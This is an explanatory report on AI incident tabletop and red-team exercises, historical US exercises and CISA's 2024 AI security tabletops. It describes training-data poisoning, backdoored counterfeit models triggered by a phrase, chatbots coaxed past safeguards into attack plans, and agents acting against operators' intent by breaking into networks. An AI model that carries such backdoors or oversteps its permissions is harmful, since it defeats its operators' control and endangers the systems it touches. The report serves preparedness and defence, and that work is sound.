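# Tabletop and red-team exercises for AI incidents in national security organisations

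## What an AI crisis exercise is and how one is built

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, soldiers or company staff face an invented emergency involving artificial intelligence and say or show how they would respond. In July 2026, for instance, members of the US Congress met at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and weighed how the country should answer AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a fictional conflict over Taiwan. The news report by DiMolfetta (2026), *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, has "war game" in its headline and "tabletop exercise" in its summary. People use the two terms loosely, but they refer to different methods, and the method limits what people can learn from an exercise.

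### Types of exercise

The usual American reference is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a manual from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters. It covers every kind of hazard, from chemical spills to terrorism. In January 2025 FEMA still listed the 2020 revision as the latest.

The manual defines a tabletop exercise as a guided discussion. A facilitator describes an event at some point in simulated time, and the players talk through their response without operating any real systems. The facilitator reminds them that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", so that they will admit when they don't know something. Such an exercise is cheap to run and can reveal that two agencies each believe the other has the authority to switch off a failing system, but it can't test whether the switch works.

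A wargame adds opponents and consequences. HSEEP calls this type of exercise a "game". Often two or more teams play under set rules, and the results of their moves are either scripted or depend on what the teams do during play. A red team, a group assigned to think and act as the adversary, is especially useful here because it reacts to the players' strategy and so tests it. Wargames and tabletops can overlap. Many tabletops run in turns, each covering one moment of the story, and if the organisers rewrite the second turn based on what players chose in the first, the exercise is close to a game, so both of DiMolfetta's labels could be fair.

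Live exercises test whether people can do what the plan requires of them. The manual divides them by scale. A drill checks a single function in one organisation against a fixed standard. In a functional exercise, staff work in real time but usually only simulate moving people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, the crews and vehicles actually move. In ITPro's *Simulating attacks*, Chris Taylor of the security firm NormCyber compares a company's live exercise to setting off a fire alarm without warning, but surprise isn't essential, and HSEEP has organisers brief the players first. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on computers or machines with little human direction, a drill might consist of timing the night shift as they cut it off from the network.

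The manual recommends a discussion for reviewing or discussing a plan, and a live exercise for finding out whether responders can carry it out. Both recommendations assume that a plan exists. Stephanie Albertina-Wright, a consultant at Palo Alto Networks, likewise told ITPro that an exercise should test an existing plan "instead of building one from scratch". HSEEP also allows discussion exercises to help develop new plans. This seems more useful for AI emergencies, since an organisation may have no plan to test. But an exercise without a plan produces a list of things a plan would need to contain rather than a test result, because the players had no standard to meet.

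### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming an organisation

"Red-teaming" has two meanings in AI. Red-teaming a model means attacking it to find its faults. US federal investigators did this when they got detailed plans for terrorist attacks out of four leading chatbots despite the safeguards, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). A red-team scenario puts an organisation under strain instead. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for "the day after" a major attack. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes the same preparations as "internal red-teaming scenarios", although the companies are testing their own response.

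Red-team tests and tabletop exercises produce different kinds of evidence. Investigators who get an attack plan from a chatbot learn something about the chatbot. Executives who rehearse a blackout may find out that nobody has the regulator's telephone number, but they learn nothing about how likely a blackout is, because they wrote it into the scenario themselves. Lawson complains that news coverage treats the scenario as evidence of the threat, and is right on that point.

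Official texts can be just as ambiguous. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, mentions "joint AI red-team exercises" with private companies. The phrase appears in a list of ways to protect advanced AI technology, alongside sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet personnel. This context suggests attacks on models and on the firms' security rather than crisis rehearsals, though the wording permits either.

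### The design steps

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to order fuel and spare parts, and wants to know whether its staff could stop the agent if it began placing orders nobody had asked for.

**Objectives.** Senior leaders set the priorities, and planners turn them into a manageable number of objectives. Under HSEEP, each should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional Central City must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it, in line with a named annex of the city's emergency plan. An observer could check both the time taken and compliance with the annex. For the ministry, an objective might be that, within 30 minutes of the first report, the duty officer identifies and reaches the person authorised to order a shutdown. "Test our readiness for rogue AI" would be too vague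 for anyone to judge afterwards whether the players had achieved it.

**Scenario.** The planners write the story only after these steps, because a story written first may be gripping and still never force the decision that the organisers want to observe. According to the manual, a scenario needs conditions that let players show what they can do, technical details such as times and damage, and a general narrative. All of it should be plausible and hard enough to justify the time spent. Adam Harrison of FTI Consulting warns in ITPro about scenarios that are too generic, too easy or "divorced from an organization's actual risks".

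Realism is harder to achieve with AI, because much of the knowledge of how an advanced model might fail is held by the company that built it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies could share their "loss scenarios" with governments, and officials could base exercises and response plans on them. These scenarios are detailed paths to an accident, produced using STPA, an engineering method that traces how poor control of a system can lead to harm. The idea is sensible, but it depends on companies giving governments candid accounts of how their own products could cause harm.

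**Injects.** An inject is new information that organisers give players during the exercise to force a decision. For live exercises, HSEEP prescribes a master list of injects in time order. Each entry gives the scenario time, the supposed sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response and the objective it serves. Tabletop planners can write injects into the scenario without compiling a full list. In the ministry's case, the entry for 10:20 might have the agent's supplier telephone the duty officer to warn that a shutdown will also halt fuel deliveries to two bases. The officer is expected to ask who has the authority to accept that consequence. If nobody asks, the organisers can use a contingency inject they have held in reserve, such as a call from the minister's office asking who is in charge.

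**Roles.** Planners normally don't play, since they know what is coming. Players usually act in their own jobs, evaluators with relevant expertise watch them, and simulators speak for organisations that are not taking part. Simulators deserve more attention than they usually get. In the ministry's exercise, whoever plays the AI company decides whether it answers the phone and whether it knows how to stop its own product, and those choices may affect the result as much as anything the players do. Travis Deforge of Abacus Group tells ITPro that finding time even for about two one-hour sessions can be hard. If the official with the authority to decide is absent, the others can only guess what that person would have decided.

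**Facilitation.** The facilitator presents the scenario, keeps the discussion on the objectives and manages the time. Some facilitators intervene much more. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*, a 2026 paper on cyber exercises, describes software that suggests injects by comparing the state of the computer systems, the prepared ideal course of events and the players' reactions. The facilitators make the final decision. They may choose an inject to get a stuck team moving, raise the pressure, test another communication channel or give people more time. When a team struggles with a problem that ought to be obvious, they pause play for less than 15 minutes to go over how to tackle it. This is plainly good practice for training, but it makes performance harder to measure. A team that got a hint and more time faced an easier crisis than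 one that didn't, and readers of the results won't know this unless somebody recorded the help.

Each evaluator works from a guide that lists the tasks to watch for under each objective. HSEEP directs evaluators to record decisions and how players reached them, who had which responsibilities, and what information passed between agencies, without attributing remarks to individuals. In a tabletop, these notes record only what players say they would do. A duty officer might say that a shutdown order would go out in ten minutes, for example, but no order is sent. Straight after play, the players hold a "hotwash", where they discuss what went well and badly while they still remember it, and the organising staff hold their own debrief. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) notes that much of this work has traditionally relied on printed sheets and manual assessment.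 The study used a free browser-based platform that supports the whole exercise, in sessions of roughly 90 minutes where players handled several incidents at once.

Evaluators compare what happened in the exercise with what should have happened under the plans, then look for the cause of each difference. They send a draft after-action report to the participating organisations, whose senior leaders review and confirm the findings. Corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline, are then agreed at a meeting. In the manual's modest example, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills.

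This last step greatly affects whether an exercise changes any rules. Dave Harvey of KPMG UK says in ITPro that an exercise without follow-up is "just a one-off event with no improvement". The leaders who confirm the findings head the organisations the exercise examined, which gives them a reason to soften the wording. Each organisation also carries out its own corrections, and under HSEEP these should be completed "at the lowest level possible". That works well for a problem like a missing phone list, but less well when the obstacle is a rule from higher up, which the players can report but cannot repeal.

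### What counts as an AI incident

Before anyone can rehearse an AI incident, somebody has to decide what one is, and two official wordings draw the line in different places.

The older comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, which ran the first federal tabletop exercise on the subject with private companies in June 2024. CISA gave its topic as "AI security incidents" and simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. This describes the exercise's scope and is not a legal definition, but it clearly focuses on security breaches that involve AI.

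The newer wording is in section 6(b) of NSPM-11, which the White House issued on June 5, 2026. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage" in AI systems, whether intentional or not. ("Spillage" is the official word for sensitive data ending up on a system not cleared to hold it.) The definition centres on damage to an AI system and covers both adversary attacks and malfunctions of the technology itself.

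Applied to concrete events, the two wordings come apart, as a plain reading of each shows.

| Event | Scope of the 2024 exercise (CISA) | Section 6(b) of NSPM-11 (White House) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tampers with an agency's AI system | Covered | Covered, as an adversarial attack |
| A bad update makes the system's answers worse | Doubtful, since there is no security breach | Covered, as unintentional degradation |
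| Secret data leaks out through the system | Covered | Covered, as data loss or spillage |
| Hackers use AI to attack an ordinary power grid | Arguable, since AI is only the weapon | Not covered unless an AI system suffers |
| An agent works as built and breaks into a network its operators never meant it to touch | Probably covered, because of the break-in | Doubtful |

The last row is the hardest to classify. The agent's action counts as an incident under CISA's wording because it broke into a network. If it had stayed within its permissions and done something else its operators didn't want, such as ordering a year's supply of fuel, there would be no breach and probably no incident. Section 6(b) is hard to apply because "degradation" implies a fall from some earlier level, and an agent that breaks into a network with great skill has not degraded.

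When an agent works as built but against its operators' wishes, the failure is one of steerability, and if nobody can then reliably direct or stop it, the usual name is loss of control. The memorandum defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, but neither term appears in section 6(b). One could still call the agent's behaviour a malfunction, since the memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required" and staying within the operators' intent is surely a requirement, but that reading strains the text. The gap has little legal effect for now, because the memorandum uses the term "AI incident response" only in the definition. It would start to matter if later guidance borrowed the wording to decide who must respond to what.

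Such a case is plausible. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) describes well-known AI agents as having been "on a hacking spree in 2026", and states in its subtitle that agents "don't go rogue". If that is right, "malfunction" is a poor label for what happened, and a definition based on malfunctions and attacks will miss the events that most need a response. A safer definition of an AI incident is an event in which an AI system fails, is attacked or acts against its operators' intent, and someone must intervene.

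### Doctrine, playbooks and waivers

Players in these exercises repeatedly encounter several kinds of rules, most of which also appear on a school trip. The school's general guidance on how teachers should run trips is its doctrine, and the sheet listing who phones whom if a child goes missing is a playbook. The school also has its own rule that each group must have two adults. The head teacher can grant a waiver that lets one group go with a single adult on one afternoon, but cannot waive the law that requires the coach driver to hold a licence.

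In government, doctrine is an organisation's official guidance on how its forces or staff should act. It leaves room for judgement. HSEEP, for example, describes itself as doctrine and encourages practitioners to "apply and adapt" it. A playbook is a plan prepared for one kind of incident. Because it is narrower than doctrine, it is often the easiest thing for an exercise to improve.

A non-statutory requirement is a rule that the executive branch made itself and can lift without a new law. It may bind officials as firmly as a statute while it lasts, but the executive can remove it quickly. NSPM-11, for example, rescinded and replaced an earlier national security memorandum in a single sentence. If an exercise shows that such a rule blocks a sensible response, the executive can fix the problem itself, but it generally needs the legislature to change a statute.

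A waiver is permission from a named authority to set a rule aside in a particular case. The rule stays in force for everyone else and applies again when the waiver runs out. Waivers often carry conditions. For example, NSPM-11 allows a waiver for certain contracts, but it lasts a year at most, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. An exercise might show that officials need a faster way to obtain a waiver, or that the rule itself is wrong, in which case a waiver only delays revising it.

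## Two earlier government exercises and what changed after them

The main exercises on AI crises date from 2024 or later, so it is too early to know what will become of their findings in the long term. Two older US exercises on other threats have longer records. In June 1997 a government red team broke into the Defense Department's computers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, and eighteen months later the department set up its first joint command to defend them. In August 2019 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They recorded that people were unsure which department was in charge and that the country would run short of masks, and both problems remained when COVID-19 arrived.

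### The route from a finding to a changed rule

In the American civilian system, the after-action report and the improvement plan, which lists the corrective actions, belong in one document. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) is the template for it. One American airport's improvement plan from 2013 has columns for the corrective action, the agency responsible, a contact person there, a start date and a completion date. The contact's name and the dates matter more than the wording of the recommendation, because with them an outsider knows whom to call, and when, to ask whether the work is finished.

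Under the *Corrective Action Program* of TEMA, Tennessee's emergency management agency, the exercise manager tracks each corrective action and reports on it until it is complete. TEMA also calls for a system to validate completed corrections. The process ends when someone with the authority signs a new policy, issues new doctrine or puts money in a budget, steps that the person tracking the action can press for but can't take.

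The Pentagon's version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program*, which has five phases. Staff collect an observation (discovery), check that it is sound (validation), fix the problem (resolution), check the fix (evaluation) and tell everyone else (dissemination). The programme carries out a legal duty of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer, and its results can include changes to doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership and education, personnel, facilities or policy. This breadth is sensible, but it also lets an office close a finding without changing the rule behind it. If a duty officer can't shut down a failing system without permission from two levels up, the easy fix is to train officers to request permission faster, which leaves the rule in place.

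The armed forces were slow to build a lessons-learned system. A 1985 report found no progress on one that an earlier report had recommended. According to the 1985 report, any such programme needs a way to record problems, a way to share those records, and a venue for making sure that somebody resolves the problems.

The venue is usually the hard part, though a finding can stall at any step. The sponsor may never attach a plan to the report. Validation may turn into an argument over whether the failure was real or a product of the scenario. The owner may lack the money or authority, and a problem shared by several agencies may have no owner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found a gap of this kind in defence against disease and biological attack. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 interagency exercises from 2009 to 2019 and found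 that the agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results. Each agency could complete its own corrective actions, and a failure involving several agencies could still recur in the next exercise.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs directed to test the Pentagon's planning and crisis response. The 1997 exercise ran from 9 to 13 June. According to a declassified military briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, it was the first large exercise to test the response to an attack on the country's information systems. Participants included the military services, five major military commands, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Transportation.

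It was a no-notice exercise, so the defenders did not get the advance briefing that is normal in civilian practice, but they knew an exercise was under way once it started. In a form, the Joint Staff (1997) arranged for a crisis team to start work at 10:00 on the first morning, follow events around the clock and inform the exercise's Chairman and Secretary of Defense.

The attackers came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. They played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies towards those countries (Martelle, 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). An interagency Blue Team recommended responses.

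The exercise simulated attacks on civilian systems but carried out real attacks on the Pentagon. In the simulated part, hackers hit power systems and overloaded the 911 emergency lines in places from Norfolk to Los Angeles. The planners based these attacks on weaknesses they had assessed with the help of public sources. In the real attacks, the red team got into many computer systems, and its methods included changing and removing data, interrupting e-mail and disrupting phone service. Its priority targets included the National Military Command Center and Pacific Command. It used only commonly available hacker tools, so nobody could dismiss the result as something only the NSA could do.

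Documents that became public two decades later show that the exercise also had a physical component. Martelle describes role-players hijacking a ship at sea, as well as fictional attacks on two satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages. The Blue Team therefore had to deal with network failures and apparent terrorism at the same time.

Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have. The military itself concluded that the Pentagon had little ability to detect a cyber attack, found attribution very difficult, and had no structure or process for coordinating its own defence. It also concluded that national decision-making was too slow for the speed of the attacks and that many legal questions needed answers. Major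 General Byron of the Marine Corps reported that it was hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, and therefore hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond.

### How much of the change the exercise caused

In December 1998 the Pentagon set up the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. After several changes of name and mandate, it became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly" to all this. The task force was clearly a predecessor of Cyber Command, but it is harder to accept that the exercise led directly to the task force, because a real attack came between the two.

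From 1 to 26 February 1998, intruders entered Defense Department computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The Pentagon code-named the incident Solar Sunrise. Military operations in the Gulf were impending, and in the worst case the intrusions were a coordinated strategic attack. Officials thought ordinary hackers were more likely, but they couldn't establish who was responsible because the intruders had routed their attacks through several other computers and the law restricted the search. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police arrested a suspected accomplice in March.

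The military briefing mentions that arrest, so it must date from at least nine months after the exercise. By then the legal issues were still unresolved, intrusion detection was insufficient, and organisational deficiencies hindered the response. The exercise alone had not led anyone to fix these problems. The briefing's call for a standing response team also appears among the lessons of Solar Sunrise, while the observations from the exercise note only that no coordinating structure existed. This suggests that the real intrusions did much to prompt the recommendation, but much of the record of the exercise is still secret and may contain an earlier one.

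There is also good evidence that the exercise mattered. The briefing says that Solar Sunrise "confirmed" the exercise's findings, which means that officials already had those findings in mind when they interpreted the attack. Otherwise they might have dismissed it as a nuisance, since it was the work of two teenagers who did no damage to systems or data. The question on the final slide is what determined and sophisticated attackers could do, and officials had seen one answer in the exercise the previous June. Martelle also credits the exercise with speeding up plans for a system of alert levels for computer networks, though this implies that the plans already existed.

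Some of the case for the exercise's importance rests on people who took part. Abernethy and Michael Sare, who led the red team, campaigned to declassify the records, and so did General John Campbell, the task force's first commander. They know the events first-hand but are also the people most likely to think the exercise was decisive. The documents support the more modest claim that the exercise identified the gap and gave officials a reason to take a minor attack seriously, and that the attack made closing the gap urgent. Nobody can show that the task force would have existed by December 1998 with only the exercise or only the attack.

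### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion involved far more organisations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prepared for it with two tabletop exercises and a seminar between January and May 2019, then ran a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and over 100 private-sector partners.

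In the scenario, tourists fall ill with a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and carry it home by air. The exercise began 47 days after doctors identified the first US case. The vaccine in the national stockpile didn't match the virus, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

The plans designated HHS as the lead agency. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department like HHS, which doesn't normally run disasters, to take charge of an unusual one, but gave it no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay them. A 2003 directive gave the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. Participants settled on having HHS lead on health and FEMA on the wider consequences. Each agency then sent the White House its own briefings for senior leaders. The briefings differed somewhat, and the recipients didn't know which to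 use.

Funding was just as uncertain. FEMA can pay other agencies from its Disaster Relief Fund after a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, but participants were unsure whether a pandemic qualified. They put the cost of manufacturing vaccines alone at $6.2 billion, and HHS noted that extra money from Congress can take more than two months to arrive.

The exercise also exposed a problem with a funding waiver. Illinois and Chicago asked for permission to spend existing preparedness grants on the outbreak. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed orally to lift the restrictions for 30 days but never put it in writing, so the states couldn't use the money. A tabletop discussion would probably have ended at the oral approval and missed the problem.

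HHS found that the country lacked enough factories or raw materials for almost all the medical goods it would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not fill the gap, because global production would fall short too. Players asked whether the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private industry for national defence, to compel companies to make more, but they had no answer by the end of the week. HHS's report doesn't settle the question either. It counts responding to an influenza pandemic as "national defense" under the Act in one passage, but warns in another that the definition doesn't explicitly include health care resources.

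States had no standard form for requesting ventilators or drugs, so they wrote what HHS called "essay-style requests". Often nobody acknowledged these, and the states sent them again.

### What had been fixed when COVID-19 arrived

HHS had written up its findings by October 2019, the date on its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019). Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, dated the covering message 9 December. The final report is from January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

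Some small changes were under way by then. HHS had a new template for its briefings to senior leaders, HHS and FEMA had recognised that they should produce a single joint briefing, and states had said they would use the results to improve their own pandemic plans. The larger changes were still recommendations. HHS recommended that the government codify how HHS would lead and pay for a response, that the White House consider a working group on the conflicting directives, and that Congress and the White House budget office consider a $10 billion emergency fund.

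No improvement plan accompanies the final report. The recommendations on authority, money and supplies have no deadlines, and the five on supply shortages don't name an agency. In his message, Kadlec asks readers to turn solutions into policies and plans "as solutions are agreed upon", which leaves open who should agree on them and by when. HHS did collect players' comments through a corrective action programme, so it may have tracked some of the work internally.

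The exercise may have prompted an executive order issued a month later, in September 2019, which directed HHS to estimate the cost of expanding domestic vaccine manufacturing, among other things. The order concerned one of the exercise's main subjects, but HHS cites it in its recommendations without claiming that the exercise led to it.

The *New York Times* revealed the draft report in March 2020, in an article also available as Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. It described federal agencies that "jockeyed over who was in charge". According to HuffPost's summary of the investigation, the administration took little action on many of the lessons. GAO's reviews of the real response also suggest this. From June 2020 they covered medical supply shortages, inconsistent guidance on reopening schools and the need to define roles and responsibilities. HHS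 had recorded similar problems in all three areas after the exercise.

HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act was unlikely, but the President made one for the pandemic on 13 March 2020, which settled that legal question.

### Why the two exercises had different results

Neither the Pentagon nor HHS acted on its exercise in time. Solar Sunrise began less than eight months after Eligible Receiver, when the same gaps were still open. COVID-19 reached the United States about five months after Crimson Contagion, which was too soon for any department to have built a mask industry. The Pentagon was luckier because its emergency frightened officials but did little harm, leaving them the rest of the year to reorganise, while HHS faced a catastrophe straight away.

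The kind of evidence also differed. The NSA team had broken into the Pentagon's computers, which is harder to dispute than a scenario. On the civilian side, the attacks were simulated, and the main effect Martelle reports is that the results informed studies such as the Marsh Report on protecting critical infrastructure. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the Pentagon runs its own networks but not the power companies. Crimson Contagion produced both kinds of evidence. The mask shortage was a projection, but two agencies actually sent competing briefings and the written waiver failed to arrive. That confusion over authority still wasn't fixed, so demonstrating a problem live is evidently not enough to get it fixed.

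Whether the department had the authority to fix its own problem explains more of the difference in what followed. Before the task force existed, a cell under Campbell on the Joint Staff handled the military response to major cyber incidents. The Defense Department could replace that cell by its own order, and Campbell went on to command the task force that replaced it. HHS could identify its problem but lacked the authority to fix it. The conflicting directives were not statutory, so the President could have rewritten them without Congress, but HHS could not. The $10 billion required an appropriation from Congress.

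The Biodefense Steering Committee could have taken responsibility for findings that crossed departments. A presidential memorandum had created the committee in 2018, with agency heads as members and the HHS secretary as chair. But in February 2020 GAO reported that the new arrangements had no clear process for joint decisions and left unclear who would make and enforce them.

After the pandemic struck, GAO tried to give the committee that role. Its 2021 report made 16 recommendations, four to each of four departments, under which the committee's staff team would set priorities for exercises and look for recurring failures in the results. The 2022 biodefense strategy abolished both the committee and the team. The White House took over leadership of the wider effort, but no other body took on their responsibilities. GAO closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid". GAO's *Biodefense*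 (2023) reported that agencies still weren't routinely monitoring exercise results together. Chris Currie, the GAO director responsible for this work, told Federal News Network that there had also been no comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19.

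## The 2024 US exercises on attacks against AI systems

CISA held tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in June and September 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook that drew on both. Crimson Contagion had produced recommendations on authority and money with no deadlines, whereas these exercises contributed to a playbook that a CISA team was already preparing. Their link to the playbook is therefore easy to establish, but its effect is harder to determine because companies are free to ignore it.

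### The participants and their purpose

CISA ran the exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry for planning for and responding to cyberattacks. The June exercise lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI specialists at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part. Government participants included the FBI, the NSA, the Defense Department and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

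Of the 13 companies that CISA named, OpenAI was the only one whose main business was building general-purpose AI models. At least four others (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) sold security for AI systems. These firms knew the attacks well, but because their business was protection against attackers, they may also have been inclined to think of an AI emergency as an attack.

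CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page lists four objectives. Three concern what the parties could tell each other or where their response plans fell short, and the fourth was to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. These objectives are loose by the standard of the HSEEP manual, since none has a time limit or a test that an observer could mark as passed or failed. That is understandable for an exercise meant to help write a plan.

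Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that part of the work was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field. Shared terms matter because an engineer who builds AI models usually sees a fall in accuracy as a quality problem, while a security analyst may see it as a sign of tampering. If the two work for different companies, neither may think of calling the other.

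The September exercise took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial services sector. More than 90 people attended, including representatives of financial firms, according to Scale AI's *Scale Hosts JCDC.AI Cyber TTX*. The players in June had helped to work out what a plan should contain. By September CISA had a draft playbook, which it tested with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their own work.

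CISA has published only the June scenario. In its account of the September exercise, Scale AI praises the range of participants but mentions no decisions they made or problems they found.

### The June scenario

CISA did not publish the exercise scenario at first, which *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) described as standard practice for tabletops. It later released the scenario document, and WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, pointed its members to it in *AI Preparedness/Resilience*. The document has three modules, each a turn of play.

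The incident begins with a spam filter trained on poisoned data. Such filters learn from example messages with labels such as "spam" and "harmless". If an attacker adds enough malicious messages labelled "harmless" to the training data, the filter learns to let similar ones through. The attacker doesn't have to break into the organisation that uses the filter, because the damage happens during training. At first, security staff may notice only that more malicious mail is arriving, which a careless update could also cause.

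Staff also download a counterfeit language model. Organisations often take ready-made models from public libraries, and a forger can offer a file that looks like a well-known model. Some model files can run hidden code as soon as somebody opens them. Ordinary security tools have a fair chance of catching that code. A forger can also train the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. This kind of tampering is much harder to find because the file then contains only the millions or billions of numbers that make up any model, and nobody can tell by looking at them that some are wrong.

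After internal data leaks in the scenario, the players have to decide whom to tell and when. These reporting decisions run to day 64 of the story, so four hours of play covered about two months. Players could agree within minutes that somebody should examine the filter's training data, but the examination itself might take specialists weeks. The exercise therefore could not show whether anyone would have the answer in time.

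One clever design choice was to bring in new government players for the third module who had not heard the first two. The likely reason is that agencies come late to real incidents, when somebody reports them, and know only what the report contains. Officials who had heard the earlier modules would already have known about the filter and the counterfeit model, and would have filled any gaps in the company's account without noticing. Newcomers could not fill those gaps, so the players could find out whether the information companies chose to share was enough for an agency to act on.

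The exercise was still easier than a real incident, because the newcomers could question people in the same building who had agreed to cooperate for an afternoon, and the company players did not have to worry about customers or shareholders. Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector during an AI incident, and helped companies do the same with government. This is a modest but real benefit, though it lasts only as long as those contacts stay in their jobs.

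### The questions it raised

An early question for the players was when a fault in an AI system becomes an incident that somebody should report. Spam filters, for example, make mistakes every day. Romans told CyberScoop that a cyber incident is one in which an AI system, or another system that an AI created, is under threat. That covers a poisoned filter but probably not one that a bad update has made worse, and the company has to investigate to tell which it has. Waiting to find the cause would delay the report, but reporting every dip in performance would flood CISA with reports of software quality problems.

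Deciding who investigates is also difficult, because no single party can reconstruct the whole chain of events. The organisation that uses the filter has the mail logs, while the supplier may hold the training data. Whoever hosted the counterfeit model may know which account uploaded it, and the genuine model's developer can best explain how the copy differs. The FBI can pursue the forger as a criminal, but catching the forger doesn't establish which of the things the filter learned were false. The Pentagon's players in 1997 had trouble telling a crime from a directed attack, and the players here might have to work out whether there was an attacker at all.

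When sharing is voluntary, companies often have the most reason to withhold the facts that investigators most need. A victim can easily share the name of a counterfeit file, and every other company benefits. Admitting that its own staff installed the file is more awkward, and describing the leaked data may involve lawyers and customers. The filter's supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret.

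The final decision is whether to switch a system back on. After an ordinary intrusion, staff can often restore a clean backup, but a backup of a poisoned model is clean only if it was made before the poisoning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists steps that an AI provider may need to take after an incident, including retraining the model or going back to a saved version known to be safe. Choosing that version requires knowing when the poisoning began. Until then, a restart could put a poisoned model back into use, and it isn't obvious whether the user, the supplier or a government agency should decide to take that risk.

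### What reached the playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. In the announcement, CISA director Jen Easterly credited about 150 specialists who had taken part in the two exercises. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) reported that feedback from the exercises inspired much of the text, and Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* confirms that the September session served to refine it. These accounts come from participating organisations or reporters who spoke to them, but there is no reason to doubt them, since CISA announced the plan in June 2024 and then carried it out. Outsiders can't match a passage in the playbook to a moment in the exercises without an after-action report, and CISA's page for the series offers only the scenario.

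The playbook's purpose seems to have narrowed. In June 2024 CISA expected it to "facilitate AI security incident response coordination efforts" between government, industry and foreign partners. In January 2025 it presented the playbook mainly as guidance on how to share information voluntarily. The title had also changed from *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook*, though Omar Santos of Cisco still used the old name in his statement for the announcement. The public record doesn't make clear why the purpose changed. Perhaps the players found that they most lacked information, or perhaps companies and agencies could agree more easily on a form to fill in than on who takes charge.

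The playbook's main tools are two checklists, one for reporting an attack in progress and one for a newly discovered vulnerability. According to Axios, the playbook also has directions for particular situations, such as reporting suspicious behaviour or passing on a published report about a new group of attackers. It is meant for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff.

Of the problems in the June scenario, this best addresses the handover in the third module. An official who arrives late could catch up by reading a completed checklist, and a company would know in advance what to put in it. The directions on suspicious behaviour also help with the misbehaving filter. A company that suspects poisoning can share the suspicion without first proving it, and it needn't decide whether it has had an "incident", because no legal duty depends on that word. This approach is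 sensible, though it leaves the company entirely free to decide when to share.

The playbook gives less guidance on investigation. One of its stated aims is to explain the actions CISA "may take" after it receives information. This is useful to a company that wonders where its report will go, but it only describes possible help and doesn't oblige the filter's supplier to open its training data or make anyone responsible for finding the cause. None of the aims CISA lists for the playbook concerns restarting a system. A company using the playbook in the June scenario would still have had to decide for itself when the filter was safe.

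### The case for voluntary sharing

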